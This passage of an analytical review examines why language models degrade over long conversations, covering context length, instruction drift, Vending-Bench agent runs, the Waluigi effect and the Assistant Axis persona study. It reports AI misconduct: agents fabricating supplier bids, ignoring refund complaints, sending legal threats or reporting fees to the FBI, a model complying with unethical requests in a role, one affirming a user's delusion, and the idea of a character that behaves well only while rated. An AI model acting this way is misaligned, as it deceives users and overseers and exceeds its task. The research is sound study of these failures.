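Scale AI's MultiChallenge benchmark points to a similar weakness. The company, which supplies data for training and testing models, reports that models seem to be worse at editing their own earlier responses than at following instructions or recalling information.

### Do the models misread the user?

Liu and colleagues accept that scores fall but dispute the reason. They argue that a user's messages leave out much of what the user wants, so the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. When the simulated user adds the next detail without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess. They claim that larger models and better training alone can't solve the problem, because a more capable model would only be better at guessing what the average user wants.

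That claim goes too far for this test. By the last turn the user has stated every detail, and the models do well when they get the same details in one message. The model has the information but doesn't use it properly. Training can apparently help, since *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training largely closes the gap on this kind of task.

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the tested model to answer. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8% to 81.9%. Both models still scored well below their results with the original instruction. A memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, which suggests that simple forgetting is not the main problem.

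However, the mediator experiment can't settle the dispute, because the tested model receives only the rewritten request, without its own earlier replies. The improvement could come from a clearer statement of what the user wants, as Liu and colleagues believe, or from the removal of old wrong answers, as one would expect from Laban and colleagues' account.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations more directly in *When Users Change Their Minds*, using conversations in which the user withdraws or replaces earlier requests. Models performed better when given a correct statement of what the user finally wanted, but still not as well as when the task came in a single message. Misreading the user can therefore explain only part of the loss.

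### Removing the model's own replies

Li and colleagues kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. If its earlier replies were the only cause of its worse performance, the model should then have done as well as when it received the whole task in one message.

Leaving out the model's earlier replies helped only slightly. It raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7, whereas splitting the instruction had lowered scores by about 19 points on average. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22.3 points on the software commands but fell by 13.3 on programming, where the old replies may have contained useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 did 14.9 points worse without its earlier replies, while the other four models did about 7 points better on average.

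A shorter context does not explain the benefit. In a sample of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points from the short replacements.

On tasks with right or wrong answers, removing the earlier replies fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones (15%) to fail. Both figures probably overstate the effect of the removal, because models don't always give the same answer twice, even at the lowest randomness setting. Some results would have changed if the researchers had rerun the final turn with the earlier replies in place.

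The small average gain may also mean that a model can fail either because its old replies remain in the context or because the details are scattered across turns. SNOWBALL gathered the details into one message but left the old replies, and performance stayed low. Li and colleagues removed the old replies but left the details scattered, and performance also stayed low. Putting all the details in one fresh message fixes both problems, which could explain why it works so much better. This is an inference across studies with different models and scoring rules, and a row of identical "Acknowledged" replies may itself have hurt performance.

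Li and colleagues also tried to find which reply caused the problem. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the original instruction, replaced one earlier reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 76 (48%) of the 157 conversations with right or wrong answers, at least one replacement turned failure into success. The researchers tried about six replies per conversation, so some of these successes were probably due to chance. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

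If early assumptions were the main cause, replacing an early reply should help more than replacing a late one. Replacing earlier replies did tend to help more, but the correlation was weak (−0.14). About 32% of the replacements helped, 58% made no difference and 11% made things worse. A user who wanted to delete the reply that caused the problem would have no simple rule for finding it.

### How typical these conversations are

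Most of this evidence comes from a simulated user that rarely objects to a wrong assumption. A real person who asked about Andrew's pastries would probably have noticed the invented croissant. Laban and colleagues still expect greater losses in real conversations, because real users also misunderstand the model, get frustrated and sometimes never supply all the details. Both arguments are plausible, and the simulations can't show which effect is larger.

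The type of task matters too. In a seventh task, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time and asked for an English translation of everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Earlier translations rarely need to change when a new sentence arrives, unlike a program, which a new requirement can change entirely. The study's main experiments did not cover creative writing or languages other than English.

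Many real messages also don't depend on a task explained over several turns. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36.4% of users' messages in real conversations with models could stand alone, and many others needed only the previous exchange. Replacing all the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its next reply unchanged, but in some conversations an error in an old reply had spread to later ones.

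## Conversation length and fading instructions

A conversation that goes wrong also gets longer, so lower accuracy after many turns could come from the errors in the context or from the amount of text. Sinha and colleagues tested these causes separately in their running-sum experiment and found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was right. If length alone lowers accuracy, a correction makes the problem slightly worse by adding text, and a restart helps even in a conversation without mistakes.

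### Adding harmless text

Researchers usually test the effect of length by surrounding the information a model needs with text it doesn't need. In the best-known early result, models answered best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the context, and did more than 30% worse when it was in the middle (*Lost in the Middle*, 2024, as reported in *The Cognitive Divergence*, 2026). The models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3, which are now several generations old. *The Cognitive Divergence* attributes the pattern to a common way of encoding position that weakens the link between distant tokens. That alone would make models do worst when the passage is at the beginning, so it can only be part of the explanation.

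*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and reported that accuracy fell as input grew, "often in surprising and non-uniform ways", even on deliberately simple tasks. The three researchers work for Chroma, whose search software helps developers send models less text. The company therefore has an interest in the result, but later studies by others also found losses.

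Even harmless text can distract a model, so *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded the context with blank spaces. With up to 30,000 tokens of spaces, scores fell by as much as 20% for Llama 3 8B and 17% for Mistral 7B, two small open models. Results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were mixed, and Gemini improved by 8.6% on one set of math problems at 30,000 tokens.

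Another way to remove the distraction is masking, which hides the padding from the model but still counts its positions. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduced the harm from masking but disputes that it measures length, because masking creates long gaps between positions that a model never meets in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens, hidden filler cost 46 points of accuracy and the same filler cost nothing when the model could read it. On the general knowledge test MMLU, a very small Qwen model scored as follows:

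| Padding (4,096-token context) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

The blanks did the most damage even though they should have been the least distracting, perhaps because models rarely see thousands of them in a row. Conversations consist of ordinary sentences, so the loss of 1.6 points with visible text is the better guide to the effect of length in a chat. The paper's title indicates that its authors think competing text matters more. In a conversation, an old wrong answer would compete directly with the right answer to the same question, so the harm from length may depend on what the extra text contains.

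### How much newer models lose

*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, at lengths of up to a million tokens. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the scores of some models dropped abruptly. Reasoning models scored higher on average at every length.

The losses differ greatly between models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and the older Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Llama also invented answers about things that weren't in the documents more often, in 54% of cases instead of 42%.

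Extra text seems to do little harm to some recent models. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested this by padding a puzzle prompt with other puzzles, without their solutions, until it grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs. But the comparison starts at 99,000 tokens, so it doesn't measure any accuracy lost before that point.

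The type of task explains some of the disagreement. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly stable between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while state tracking declined steadily. State tracking means following something through a series of changes, and missing one change makes the result wrong. A model needs only recall to repeat a departure time stated at the start of a conversation, but it needs state tracking if the user has since changed that time three times.

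*General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were still least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the context, even in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. An ordinary chat can reach 16,000 tokens in forty exchanges of 400 tokens each. But most of the large losses described above occurred with much longer inputs, so length alone is a better reason to restart a long programming session than an ordinary chat.

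### Why an instruction given once loses influence

Each attention head in a transformer divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can read. Suppose an instruction has $m$ tokens, each of which gets $w$ times as much attention as an ordinary token, and the context contains $n$ other tokens. The instruction's share is then

$$\frac{mw}{mw+n}.$$

For a 20-token instruction with $w=10$, the share is 50% when there are 200 other tokens, 9% when there are 2,000, and 1% when there are 20,000. But $w$ can increase as the text grows, because an attention head that specifically detects instructions can give them more weight. The small effect of neutral filler suggests that models compensate fairly well.

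Imitation is another possible cause. Once the model has written a few replies that break an instruction, those replies act as examples for the next one, as research on in-context learning would predict. The instruction may also be ambiguous. If a user writes "Answer like Shakespeare" above a question about vaccines, it isn't clear whether the model should answer the next question in the same style.

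In one test in *DIAL* (2026), researchers asked the small model Gemma 2 9B once to express a concept, such as Shakespeare, in its replies, and then sent it ten different requests in the same conversation. Two other models scored how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the average score fell from 1.44 on the first turn to 0.64 on the second and 0.20 on the tenth. With no instruction, the model scored 0.16 on the tenth turn, so the instruction's effect had almost disappeared by then. When the user restated the instruction in every message, the tenth reply scored 1.27.

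The score fell by more than half after a single exchange, which is too fast to explain only by attention spreading over a longer text. The model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first request. Telling it to follow the instruction in every later reply would have tested this. The experiment also measures how well restating the instruction prevents drift, not how well it repairs it, because the model with repeated instructions never built up a history of replies without the concept. A single reminder on the tenth turn would have tested recovery.

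The paper's main subject is a small add-on that strengthens or weakens an instruction by adjusting the model's internal state at every token, however long the conversation becomes. The instruction-following score still fell from 1.55 on the first turn to 1.13 on the second and 0.69 on the tenth, so the model losing track of the instruction isn't the only problem. The developers had trained the add-on only on single exchanges. When they trained another version with unrelated earlier messages in the context, its overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original version's was 0.75 on the tenth. Much of this fading therefore seems to come from a lack of training on long conversations rather than from a fixed limit.

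### When the software cuts or summarizes old messages

An instruction can also drop out of the context. Some software sends the model only the most recent part of a conversation. If it keeps the last 30,000 tokens and each exchange takes 400, the first message is lost after 75 exchanges. The model then can't follow an instruction in that message, however well it handles long text, unless later messages repeat it or the software stores it elsewhere. In that case, a reminder restores the instruction as well as emphasizing it. Dropping old messages also removes early errors, so it can help a conversation recover as well as harm it.

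*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. The researchers let the history grow naturally, compressed it, or padded it with extra text. Agents with the natural history had the highest success rate at every length. Compression made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Padding lowered success but did not speed up that decline.

Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural version, 0.67 with padding and 0.50 with compression. If all three versions had started at 90% on two-step tasks, success on 32-step tasks would have been about 61% in the natural version, 65% with padding and 36% with compression. The paper concludes that the number of dependent steps, rather than the amount of text, causes the decline, and warns that cutting the context to save money is likely to backfire.

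A longer task offers more chances to fail, so the decline does not mean that the agents got worse as they went along. If a task counts as solved only when every step is right, and each step has the same independent risk of failure, the odds of success must at least halve each time the number of steps doubles. In the natural version, the odds fell by only about a third per doubling, perhaps because the agents repaired some of their mistakes or because failures clustered in certain runs.

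Repeatedly summarizing earlier summaries of a conversation could make them less useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found a similar problem with lessons a model had stored from earlier tasks, which became less useful as the model kept rewriting them. The paper distinguishes this from compressing a conversation.

### Does drift level off?

Drift is a gradual move away from the instructions or conduct with which a conversation began. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at some level instead of continuing to grow, and that reminders lower that level.

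They measured drift as the distance between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation along with the original goal. For each token, a language model gives every possible continuation $y$ a probability. If the tested model's probabilities are $q(y)$ and GPT-4.1's are $p(y)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the tested model gives two words a 50% chance each and GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. It grows quickly when the tested model gives high probability to words that are very unlikely under GPT-4.1.

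The divergence measures distance from GPT-4.1, not from the user's instructions. A model could follow every instruction and still have a high divergence if it used words that GPT-4.1 would rarely choose. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a proxy, and they also had another OpenAI model, o1, rate replies from 1 to 5.

They ran two kinds of conversation. In the first, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns and had to keep to three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. The user made requests that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote, and reminders of the rules came on turns 3 and 6. This tests how the model handles conflicting instructions more than whether it forgets earlier ones, and a real user who asked for an anecdote might be glad to get it.

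The second kind used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines. The tested models played the customer, who had a fixed goal such as exchanging a keyboard, and the reminders came on turns 4 and 7. These are the averages over all turns:

| Model playing the customer | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminders | Rating, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
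| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders lowered the divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the ratings by about half a point or more. The effect on later turns was probably larger, since the averages include the turns before the first reminder. For most models the divergence fell right after a reminder, but in some cases it then rose again. This is evidence of partial recovery that doesn't always last. But the reminders weren't compared with a neutral message, and elsewhere the paper gives quite different ratings for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.1 without reminders and 4.6 with them.

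### Problems with the equilibrium argument

Dongre and colleagues describe the change in divergence from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic tendency to drift or return, $\eta_t$ is random noise no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of an intervention such as a reminder. The resting level $D^*$ is where the expected change is zero. They then state a limit on how far the divergence can be from this level:

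$$|D_t-D^*| \le \lambda^t\,|D_0-D^*| + \frac{\epsilon-\bar\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the interventions and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of any deviation that remains after each turn.

This formula cannot be right when interventions are stronger than the noise. With $\lambda=0.5$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\bar\delta=2$, the last term is −2 and the first shrinks toward zero, so the formula eventually requires a distance to be negative. The sign is wrong because reminders push the divergence away from the level it would have had without them, so they should increase the permitted distance from that level. For interventions of constant strength $\delta$, the last term should be $(\epsilon+\delta)/(1-\lambda)$. This correction does not affect the idea that reminders lower the resting level. However, the model cannot support the claim that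 drift stays bounded, because choosing a $\lambda$ below 1 already assumes it.

The evidence for that assumption comes from a regression. For each model, the researchers fitted the line $D_{t+1}-D_t = a + bD_t$ and took a negative slope $b$ as a sign of a force that pulls the conversation back. The estimated resting level is $-a/b$. But a series of die rolls would also give a negative slope, because the roll after a six is usually lower and the roll after a one is usually higher. If $D_t$ is just a constant $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then

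$$b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(D_{t+1}-D_t,\;D_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(D_t)} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = -1,$$

and the line explains half of the variation in the changes. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. For GPT-4.1 measured against itself, the figures were −0.96 and 49%. These are almost exactly what pure noise would produce.

A slope close to −1 suggests that any upward trend was small compared with the noise. It doesn't show that a model is pulled back after it drifts. A negative slope alone doesn't rule out growth either, since a steadily rising series with some noise also has one.

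The most favorable result, a fall in Llama 3.1 8B's estimated resting level from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders, has a further problem. Values this high match the rewriting task, not the customer service conversations. The lower figure also comes with a slope of −2.44, so a deviation of 1 above the resting level would become 1.44 below it on the next turn and 2.07 above it on the turn after that. The swings would keep growing and never settle at 17.6. The estimate is probably just imprecise, since each eight-turn conversation has only seven changes. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes the shift as consistently downward.

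Even a sound estimate would not show recovery, because a conversation can settle at a bad level. For example, a model that broke the word limit on every turn after the third would have a stable divergence but would never get back on track. In the customer service conversations, the average ratings without reminders were below 3 out of 5. Eight turns are also too few to detect slow drift. The higher ratings with reminders are still useful evidence that restating a goal helps, whether or not the equilibrium theory is right.

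### Agents that run for thousands of messages

Much longer runs show failures that an eight-turn test would miss. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens, but the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of history at a time. It could save notes outside that window.

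Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with $2,218 on average over five runs. A person who played once for five hours ended with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually over a small misunderstanding. For example, on the expected delivery date, the model tried to stock goods that would arrive later that day, got an error, and tried to fix a nonexistent problem when it only needed to wait and check again.

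In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. OpenAI's o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived, and then sent its supplier daily legal threats, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

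Backlund and Petersson write that models "rarely recover" from such episodes, but some did. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and it later began to write about itself as a character in a story. More than 800 messages after declaring failure, it noticed the date of an old delivery email, had the goods stocked and made some sales.

The models got little help recovering. Whenever a model failed to use a tool, the software replied, "Continue on your mission by using your tools." This reminder restated the task but left out the fact that the goods had arrived. Including that fact would probably have helped more, since supplying the answer in Tran's trivia test repaired far more errors than saying that the answer was wrong. The 30,000-token window didn't help much either. A sliding window drops the oldest text first, so it discards the good work from before the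 collapse and keeps the latest confused messages. Rewinding removes those messages and preserves the earlier work.

### Did the runs fail because the context was full?

Backlund and Petersson argue that context length can't fully explain the collapses. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day sales stopped and the average day the context window filled. With only nine data points, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its window would have filled on day 111. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81.

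Even that high figure wouldn't show that a full window causes failure. A model that writes less each day takes more days both to fill its window and to make a given number of mistakes, so the two dates would tend to rise together anyway.

The comparison of dates is more convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. A collapse can therefore happen before the window is full, and a full window need not cause one immediately, though it could still raise the risk each day. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with the larger windows, which suggests that length does some harm. But they tested only one small model this way, with five runs per setting, and it also collapsed with the smallest window.

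### How newer models do

Andon Labs, which created the test, has since made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average bank balance over five runs.

The best Vending-Bench scores have risen. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 reached more than $7,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the record to a version of the test in which models compete, but TechFeed lists $11,182 as the solo result and puts Opus 5's competitive balance at about $7,000. Opus 4.8, however, did worse than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

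A model that stopped selling in the first weeks would soon run out of money, so an average above $11,000 means that at least some runs stayed productive for much of the year. The average doesn't show how many runs went off track or whether any recovered. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, but poor negotiation could account for part of the difference even if no run collapsed.

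A run can also have a high balance and still be off track because the model did things the developer doesn't want. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

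## Changes of character and harmful conversations

When a model starts behaving badly, for example by inventing supplier bids or turning hostile to a user, supplying a fact or restating an instruction may not help. The best-known argument that a conversation can't recover from such a change is the "Waluigi effect", which Cleo Nardo described in March 2023. It is named after a video game character, the scheming counterpart of the good-natured Luigi.

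### A hidden opposite

Language models learn from text by and about many kinds of people, so predicting the next reply in a dialogue involves estimating what kind of character is speaking. A developer who wants a polite, honest assistant can describe one in the system prompt. In ordinary text, though, virtues and rules often appear near their opposites. In a novel that opens by praising a butler's perfect loyalty, the butler may later betray his employer, and a forum that bans a topic probably has members who keep raising it. Nardo also argues that once a long list of traits has specified a character, its opposite can be specified just by reversing them. The model should therefore give some probability to a second character, who acts like the helpful assistant for now but has contrary aims.

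Each reply is evidence about which character is speaking. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{opposite}\mid\text{reply})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid\text{reply})}=\frac{P(\text{opposite})}{P(\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{opposite})}{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{helpful})}.$$

Suppose the hidden opposite starts with a probability of 20% and misbehaves in 10% of its replies, while the helpful character never misbehaves. A good reply is only weak evidence for the helpful character, because the opposite also gives good replies nine times out of ten. After ten good replies, the opposite still has a probability of 8%. But a single hostile reply raises it to 100%, because the helpful character would never have written it. Later good replies can't lower that probability, since the opposite would write those too, so on this argument the model can switch from the helpful character to the opposite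 but not back.

### Problems with the argument

The conclusion depends on the helpful character never misbehaving. But a helpful assistant might be rude by mistake or play a villain at the user's request, and many fictional heroes pretend to be villains. If the helpful character writes a hostile reply 1% of the time, one such reply multiplies the odds that the model is playing the hidden opposite by ten, and each good reply divides those odds by 1.1.

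| Replies so far | Probability of the opposite if the helpful character never misbehaves | If it misbehaves 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Ten good | 8% | 9% |
| Then one hostile | 100% | 49% |
| Then ten good | 100% | 27% |
| Then ten more good | 100% | 13% |

It still takes about 24 good replies to undo the damage from one hostile reply, but the change is now reversible.

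A long conversation won't necessarily end in the hidden character, even if the helpful character never misbehaves. A model that draws its replies from these probabilities will produce a hostile reply in at most 20% of conversations, however long they run, because each good reply makes the next one less likely to be hostile. Nardo originally claimed that any conversation will end in the hidden character if it goes on long enough, but later conceded that the switch is not inevitable.

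The claim could still hold for a model with a short context window. If the model reads only the last ten replies, the probability of the hidden opposite never falls below 8%, so the chance of a hostile reply never falls below 0.8% per turn. More than 90% of conversations would then include a hostile reply within 300 turns. But that reply would also drop out of the window after ten turns, so the conversation would stay hostile only if the character, once revealed, misbehaved often enough to keep a recent example in the window. Today's context windows also hold far more than ten replies, which further weakens this argument.

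A more basic objection is that the argument bases its odds on fiction and internet text, but developers also train chat models on conversations in which an assistant behaves well. If those conversations include small slips followed by a return to good behavior, the model can learn that assistants recover. Nardo replies that a character hiding the opposite traits would pass the same training, because it behaves well while people are rating it. That explains how such a character might survive training, but not how probable it is afterward.

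### Bing's limit on turns

As evidence, Nardo cited published conversations with Bing's chat mode in which the model turned rude and never became polite again. People had collected these conversations because they went badly. A chat in which Bing was rude once and then recovered would have been less likely to attract attention, so the collection can't show how often Bing recovered.

Microsoft had already limited Bing chats to five turns by then. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the limit to February 17 and links it to incidents in which journalists and researchers made Bing "emotional" or confused, or got it to reveal internal information. According to Know Your Meme, someone first applied the phrase "Waluigi effect" to Bing on Twitter three days later, and Nardo's article followed on March 2. Microsoft therefore didn't get the idea from Nardo,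 but someone who believed the theory would have recommended the same limit.

A limit on turns works even if the model never recovers. If each turn has a 1% chance of sending a conversation off track, 5% of conversations go wrong within five turns and 26% within 30. Stopping at five turns also ends every conversation, good or bad. Microsoft expected few people to mind its five-turn limit, because most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But many users asked for longer chats. Four days later, in a post that TipRanks quotes, the company attributed the limit to "a handful of cases" and raised it to six turns.

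| Date | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17, 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| Late February 2023 | 6 | 60 |
| March 2023 | 20 | 200 |
| June 2023 | 30 | 300 |
| April 2024, business customers of Copilot | No limit | No limit |

The increases followed technical changes. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model sometimes confused its own answers with search results or the user's questions in long sessions. Microsoft added tags that marked where each piece of text came from. If this confusion caused some of the strange replies, part of the apparent change of character was a fault in how the software presented the conversation to the model, and Microsoft could repair it.

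Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports the June increase. When users asked for 40 or 50 turns that autumn, a Microsoft executive answered that nobody reached 30, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). Microsoft (2024) then announced that it was removing the limit for business customers of Copilot, its assistant for Office software, while also giving them priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. Some still saw the old message in May, including Zhamatix (2024), who reported it in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*.

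Microsoft evidently came to see long conversations as an acceptable risk. Its decisions don't show whether conversations recovered more often or just went wrong less often, because the company changed both the model and the software around it.

Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in extreme cases. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 tended to do so when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after repeated refusals and attempts to redirect them. Anthropic added the feature because the model appeared averse to such exchanges, so the feature isn't evidence that Claude would otherwise have changed character.

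### Measuring distance from the usual character

A transcript can't show whether a polite reply comes from a helpful character or from its opposite pretending to be helpful. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent tokens as the model processes text. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognizable traits.

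In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model has moved from its usual character. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive mind. For each character, the researchers wrote five system prompts and asked 240 questions with each prompt, for a total of 1,200 replies. They discarded replies in which another model judged that the character didn't come through, and averaged the activations over the rest. They also recorded the models answering the same questions in their usual character.

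The researchers then calculated the direction along which the characters differed most. It was almost the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and sea monsters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, with the model's ordinary character close to that extreme. To get a direction that they could compute for any model, they subtracted the average of the role-playing characters from the ordinary character:

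$$v = a_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i,$$

where $a_{\text{default}}$ is the model's average activation as itself and $a_i$ is its average activation as character $i$. They call $v$ the Assistant Axis. Projecting the activations for a reply onto this axis gives a single number, which is lower the further the model has moved from its usual character.

The axis also affects behavior. When prompts told the models to play a character likely to help with harmful requests, 65% to 89% of replies were harmful. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations pushes the model toward its usual character, and this greatly reduced the share of harmful replies. Most of the reduction came from harmless answers rather than refusals.

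These results don't fit the idea of a hidden opposite very well. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models hard in the other direction, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose, while Qwen often claimed to be a human with a birthplace and years of experience. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the usual character on this axis, but playing the demon leads to more harmful replies. A model that has left its usual character can therefore take on many others, only some of which are dangerous.

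### Which conversations cause drift

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for each pairing of models. The tested models stayed near their usual character when they helped with programming or writing. They drifted in therapy-like conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI, although the simulated users had no instructions to attack them. The tested models had no system prompt, so this drift differs from the loss of task instructions that Dongre and colleagues tried to measure.

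The researchers next tested whether each message moves a model by a certain amount from its current position, or whether the latest message largely determines where it ends up. They converted 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the next reply's position on the axis. The summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If drift built up through small pushes, the messages should have predicted the movement much better.

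This is encouraging for recovery, because a different kind of message should then produce a different kind of reply. But it doesn't prove that the earlier conversation has no influence. Successive messages in a conversation resemble each other, so the latest one partly reflects those before it. A stricter test would add the same final message to conversations with different histories and compare the replies.

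Another of Lu and colleagues' experiments does suggest that earlier turns affect later ones. They gave a model a role and an unrelated question on the first turn, then a harmful request on the second. The further the first reply was from the model's usual character, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so that distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. But the instruction to play the role was still in the context on the second turn, so the effect may come from the instruction rather than the earlier reply.

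### What brings the model back

Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing requests, and practical how-to questions kept the models close to their usual character. The models drifted after users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their experience is like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress.

In a staged conversation, the first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. Questions about the character's background moved it further from its normal range on the axis. When the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, it moved back and eventually reached that range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the researchers' repeated runs, though it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

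Qwen therefore recovered without a restart, even though the text that set up the role was still in its context. This is evidence against the claim that such a change is permanent, although one conversation can't establish how common recoveries are. The recovery was also partial, since Qwen still complied in the other half of the runs. Someone who believes in the Waluigi effect could say that the hidden character was pretending to be the assistant again. The activations are some evidence against this because they had also moved back, but they might do the same if a character started to play the assistant.

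When users object to a model's behavior by saying "You're hiding your real self" or "Why are you acting like this?", they ask it to reflect on itself, which is the kind of message that came before drift. Asking for a specific, practical task may bring the model back more reliably than arguing about its personality. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches, so this is an inference from their categories.

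A worrying message doesn't always bring a model back, either. In another staged conversation, Qwen at first gave cautious answers about whether it was conscious, but as the user kept pressing, it began to endorse their belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind. When the user mentioned that family members were concerned, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and continued to encourage the belief. The family's concern was a reason to change course, but the user hadn't asked Qwen to, and the subject stayed the same. Lu and colleagues also note that users can deliberately cause drift by escalating gradually over a long conversation.

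### Holding the activations in range

Developers who control the model can act on the activations directly. Lu and colleagues tested a method called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far along the axis. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted projection, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0).$$

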